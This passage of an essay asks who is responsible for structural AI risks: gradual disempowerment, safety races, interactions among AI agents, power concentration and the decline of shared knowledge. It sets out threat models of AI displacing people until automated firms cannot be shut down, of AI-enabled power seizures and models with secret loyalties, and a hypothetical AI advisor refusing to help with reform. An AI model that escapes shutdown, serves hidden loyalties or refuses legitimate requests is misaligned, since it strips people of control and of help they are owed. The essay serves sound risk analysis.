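The closest existing evidence comes from countries that depend on oil or mineral revenue. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* argues that such states typically treat their citizens worse than states that depend on income taxes, because they don't need their citizens' work. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a loss of dependence on taxpayers, at least if they are already in place. But Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers, officials and workers, and Kulveit and his co-authors worry about AI taking over those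 roles too.

An invented example shows why nobody would be answerable. Suppose 100 employers each do 1 percent of a country's essential work, and workers can force concessions by striking as long as people do at least 30 percent of that work. If 80 employers automate, people do only 20 percent, and strikes no longer work. Any one of the 80 can point out that keeping its staff would have raised the figure only to 21 percent, and strikes would still have failed. To restore the workers' power, ten employers would have to rehire people at the same time, and each would have higher costs than the 70 that didn't.

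Critch and Russell told a similar story two years earlier. In it, managers adopt software that does most of their jobs, and companies that insist on human workers can't match their competitors' prices. Automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing then trade mainly with one another, until they can keep going without outside input. By the time everyone is sure the companies are doing harm, people rely on them for basic needs and can't safely shut them down. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and must then protect the trees.

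AI developers aren't the obvious owners of this risk, because each model in the scenario works as intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of addressing it would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. Those jobs belong to labor ministries, tax authorities and welfare agencies, few of which have reason to think they work on AI safety.

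### Is gradual disempowerment a real danger?

80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely any of this is, and lists the possibility that AI will solve the problem for us. One optimist argued that people with wise and obedient AI systems would ask them for advice and hear about the danger in time. A critic replied that the system might tell its owner that only a massive reform of government would help, and then refuse to assist with anything so destabilizing. Advice also doesn't remove competition. In the example with 100 employers, every one of them could receive an accurate warning and still automate, because rehiring workers on its own would cost an employer money and change nothing. AI would help more if it helped the employers reach and enforce an agreement.

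The most developed scholarly objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and his co-authors, along with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for describing only feedback that makes the danger worse, so that society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks this ignores most of what historians and sociologists know about how people reinterpret, resist and sometimes refuse new technologies. He expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumor can ruin a healthy bank by making customers rush to withdraw their money.

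This is a good reason to doubt any smooth path to disempowerment, but a weaker reason to expect that people would win. Strikes, boycotts and elections work because somebody needs the workers, customers or voters, and the argument for disempowerment is that this need will disappear. Opposition would therefore have its best chance early, when the harm is still hard to see. Jedlička uses historical cases to widen the range of possible futures and doesn't estimate how often resistance would succeed.

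Others complained that the idea was too vague. A reader of *Gradual disempowerment*, the LessWrong post that presented the paper, wanted more concrete scenarios and more detail about the facts they depended on. Vagueness also affects ownership, because a government can't easily make an agency responsible for something nobody knows how to measure.

People also disagree about whether it would be bad for humanity to give up control to AI systems. Humans might flourish in a society run by benevolent AI systems, or might willingly hand the future to AI systems they considered worthy successors. 80,000 Hours is more concerned that humanity could give up control unintentionally, in a way few people would endorse.

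### Who works on it

By late 2026, gradual disempowerment had a small research community. 80,000 Hours names four organizations where people might be able to study it: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (which led the 2025 paper), Forethought, Rethink Priorities and the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It gives no head count for this risk, but estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control and that the number is "in the tens" for many other risks from AI. The 1,000 figure comes from the 2025 count of technical and governance workers together, so it covers more than alignment.

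David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, helped organize a workshop in July 2025 on how civilization might stay stable after very advanced AI arrives. He hoped it would make more people realize that "there is still basically no plan or positive ..." according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. He also worried that it would instead give the impression that experts were calmly handling the situation. 80,000 Hours agrees with Duvenaud that nobody has a convincing proposal yet. The organizers announced a third workshop for May 2026.

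There may be no plan partly because few people have tried to make one. One of the people who wrote the 2025 paper later published a list of small projects, and thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. 80,000 Hours suggests people from philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science would be especially useful, as well as people from machine learning.

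Kulveit and his co-authors suggested remedies that would need equally varied owners. A statistics office could track how much the economy and political decision-making depend on people. A finance ministry could tax income from AI more heavily. Machine learning researchers could build AI delegates that represent ordinary people's interests and can still compete with other systems. No existing body is responsible for making these measures work together. If all four research organizations dropped the subject, they would disappoint some colleagues and perhaps a funder, but nobody could hold them accountable for the risk itself.

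### Four other candidates

The table applies the four tests to gradual disempowerment and four other structural risks as they stood in late 2026. The entries are judgments, and someone who defined the risks more narrowly would get different answers.

| Risk | Who has a mandate | Skills | Resources | Who is answerable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody | Scattered across many fields | A few small groups | Nobody | Unowned |
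| Competitive pressure to cut safety | Regulators, inside their own borders | Good | Moderate in Europe, small between countries | Companies, for their own models | Partly owned inside the EU, unowned between countries |
| Interactions among different developers' AI agents | Financial regulators, for trading | Growing | Small outside finance | Nobody outside finance | Unowned outside finance |
| Concentration of power | Antitrust authorities, courts and legislatures | Good on firms and states, thin on AI | Large in general, tiny for AI | Public authorities, for the older forms | Older forms owned, AI-specific forms mostly unowned |
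| Decline in shared knowledge | Nobody, for the problem as a whole | Scattered | Small | Nobody | Unowned |

Competitive pressure has changed the most. Every chip a company uses for safety research is one it can't use to make its models more capable, and companies fear falling behind. 80,000 Hours quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, saying he would rather risk "misspending a couple of hundred billion" dollars than be late to superintelligence. Ten years ago, no regulator had the job of limiting this pressure. The European Commission can now fine companies that break the EU's common rules for the most capable models, though it has no duty to measure the race. The United States and China hold talks, but there is no joint body that either has to answer to.

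Responsibility for harm from interactions among AI agents is harder to assign. If one company's purchasing agent and another company's sales agent settle into a pattern that hurts everyone else, each developer can show that its agent passed every test. After 2010, stock exchanges and their regulators had the authority and the incentive to deal with this kind of problem, but agents that negotiate contracts or book freight have no equivalent supervisor. A company that runs a marketplace for agents could become one. The Cooperative AI Foundation has taken on part of the research, but it can't make anyone follow its advice. This is also the risk that it makes the least sense to leave to governance specialists, because most of the research needs machine learning skills.

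Many people already work to limit concentrated power, including judges, antitrust officials and journalists, but very few of them study how AI could help a small group escape those limits. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) counted "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working on that risk, and even fewer full time. She found technical measures, such as checking models for secret loyalties, quite tractable, but thought the economic forces that favor concentration might be very hard to change. She thought it was too early to judge how tractable the problem is as a whole, because "so few people have tried anything."

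80,000 Hours ranks concentration of power among its top three problems, yet Hadshar advised most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because clumsy plans could backfire. That advice may be sensible, but it also slows the growth of the group that might take ownership of the risk. Funders have become more interested. When Hadshar announced her article in a forum post, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a member of Coefficient Giving's staff invited people with plans to work on the risk to apply for money to change careers. The staff member hoped that ten times as many people would be usefully working on it by 2027, and expected the first 50 to have a rough time.

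Shared knowledge means people's ability to find out what is going on and agree on enough of it to act together. Hadshar suspects that a decline in shared knowledge has an early point of no return, because people who can't make sense of events will probably lose every other struggle too. She found "surprisingly little analysis" of how AI could cause such a decline or how to prevent it. She hoped she had missed existing work but thought it more likely that there wasn't much.

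Researchers have long studied propaganda and false rumors, and European rules require some AI companies to check whether a model could manipulate people. But shared knowledge could decline without manipulation. Thousands of websites could each publish cheap, mostly accurate AI text, until readers had no practical way to tell which sites had checked anything. No single publisher would have done much wrong, and evaluators testing any one model would find nothing alarming.

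None of the five risks has gained a complete owner. Within the EU, companies' pressure on one another to cut back on safety has gained a partial owner, and trading algorithms have had one since regulators responded to the flash crash. Researchers now study AI-enabled seizures of power, and funders support that research, but no official has a duty to prevent such seizures. Gradual disempowerment, the decline in shared knowledge, races between countries and interactions among agents outside finance still have no owner.

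### How risk managers assign duties

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists unresolved problems at each stage of risk management: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. It also names the actors best placed to work on them, such as developers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers and outside evaluators. Its 29 authors include both technical and governance researchers, among them Stephen Casper and Robert Trager.

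Ziosi and colleagues organized this work by stage and deliberately did not start from a fixed list of risks. That suits a company that wants a sound procedure for whatever dangers its model turns out to have. But a reader can't look up who is responsible for gradual disempowerment, because the duties are tied to steps in a process that an organization mostly carries out for its own systems.

Risk managers first decide what the system is for and where its boundaries are. They can include economic and political conditions at this point, so a company can ask how its model might affect a race or the job market. But the company would still be examining its own contribution. If 80 employers each commissioned an excellent assessment, each could correctly conclude that its own decision made hardly any difference. The paper also covers measures for the wider "ecosystem", not just for one model or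 product, and structural risks would fit most naturally there.

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems into three kinds: those on which scientists lack a consensus, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established methods of risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it well. The first kind resembles a risk that someone owns but hasn't solved, and the third resembles one that someone owns but neglects. They have no separate category for problems that are nobody's job. They may not have needed one, since they name suitable actors for the problems they find, but a university laboratory, for example, can be the best place to study a problem without having a duty to study it.

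Their work still shows progress since 2016, when few people asked who should manage each risk from AI. They also caution that a short list of problems in an area may mean that researchers don't understand it well enough to name them. This probably applies to structural risks more than to most.

### Do governments own whatever is left?

One could reply that every risk has an owner, because governments are responsible for public safety in general. They can raise taxes, hire experts and pass laws, and in a democracy voters can remove them. On this view, a technical researcher who ignores gradual disempowerment has left it to the government, as she does with sanitation.

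Governments sometimes take on a problem that nobody had assigned to them, as Britain did when it set up its AI testing institute in 2023. After the flash crash, regulators already had the authority they needed and used it quickly. In both cases, officials acted after something had alarmed them.

A slow structural harm may never produce a visible crisis. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that institutions prioritize visible crises over structural risks that are hard to see, and that this habit could help remove people from important decisions. The workshop paper is about a world in 2049, so its argument concerns the future and is not a record of what governments have done. But the habit is familiar. Voters can punish a minister for a stock market crash much more easily than for a small annual fall in the share of decisions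 that people make.

Thompson's problem also began inside governments. Even if everyone agrees that the state should prevent gradual disempowerment, the labor ministry may consider it a question of technology, the technology ministry may consider it a question of jobs, and the finance ministry may wait for either of them to ask for money. A general duty becomes useful when somebody makes it a particular official's job. People rely on agencies, inspectors and engineers to keep lead out of food and to maintain sewers, not on the government's general concern for their health.

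Two of the five risks would also make the government a less reliable owner. If gradual disempowerment begins, the state may come to depend less on its citizens and so have less reason to protect them from further disempowerment. If power becomes concentrated, the people running the government may be the ones who benefit. While they still had the influence, citizens would need to set up courts, legislatures or other independent bodies to own these two risks.

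So governments can appoint an owner for these risks, but they don't own them by default. Inside one country, a legislature could require an agency to track how far institutions still depend on people and to report every year. For a race between countries, several governments would first have to agree on whom to appoint.
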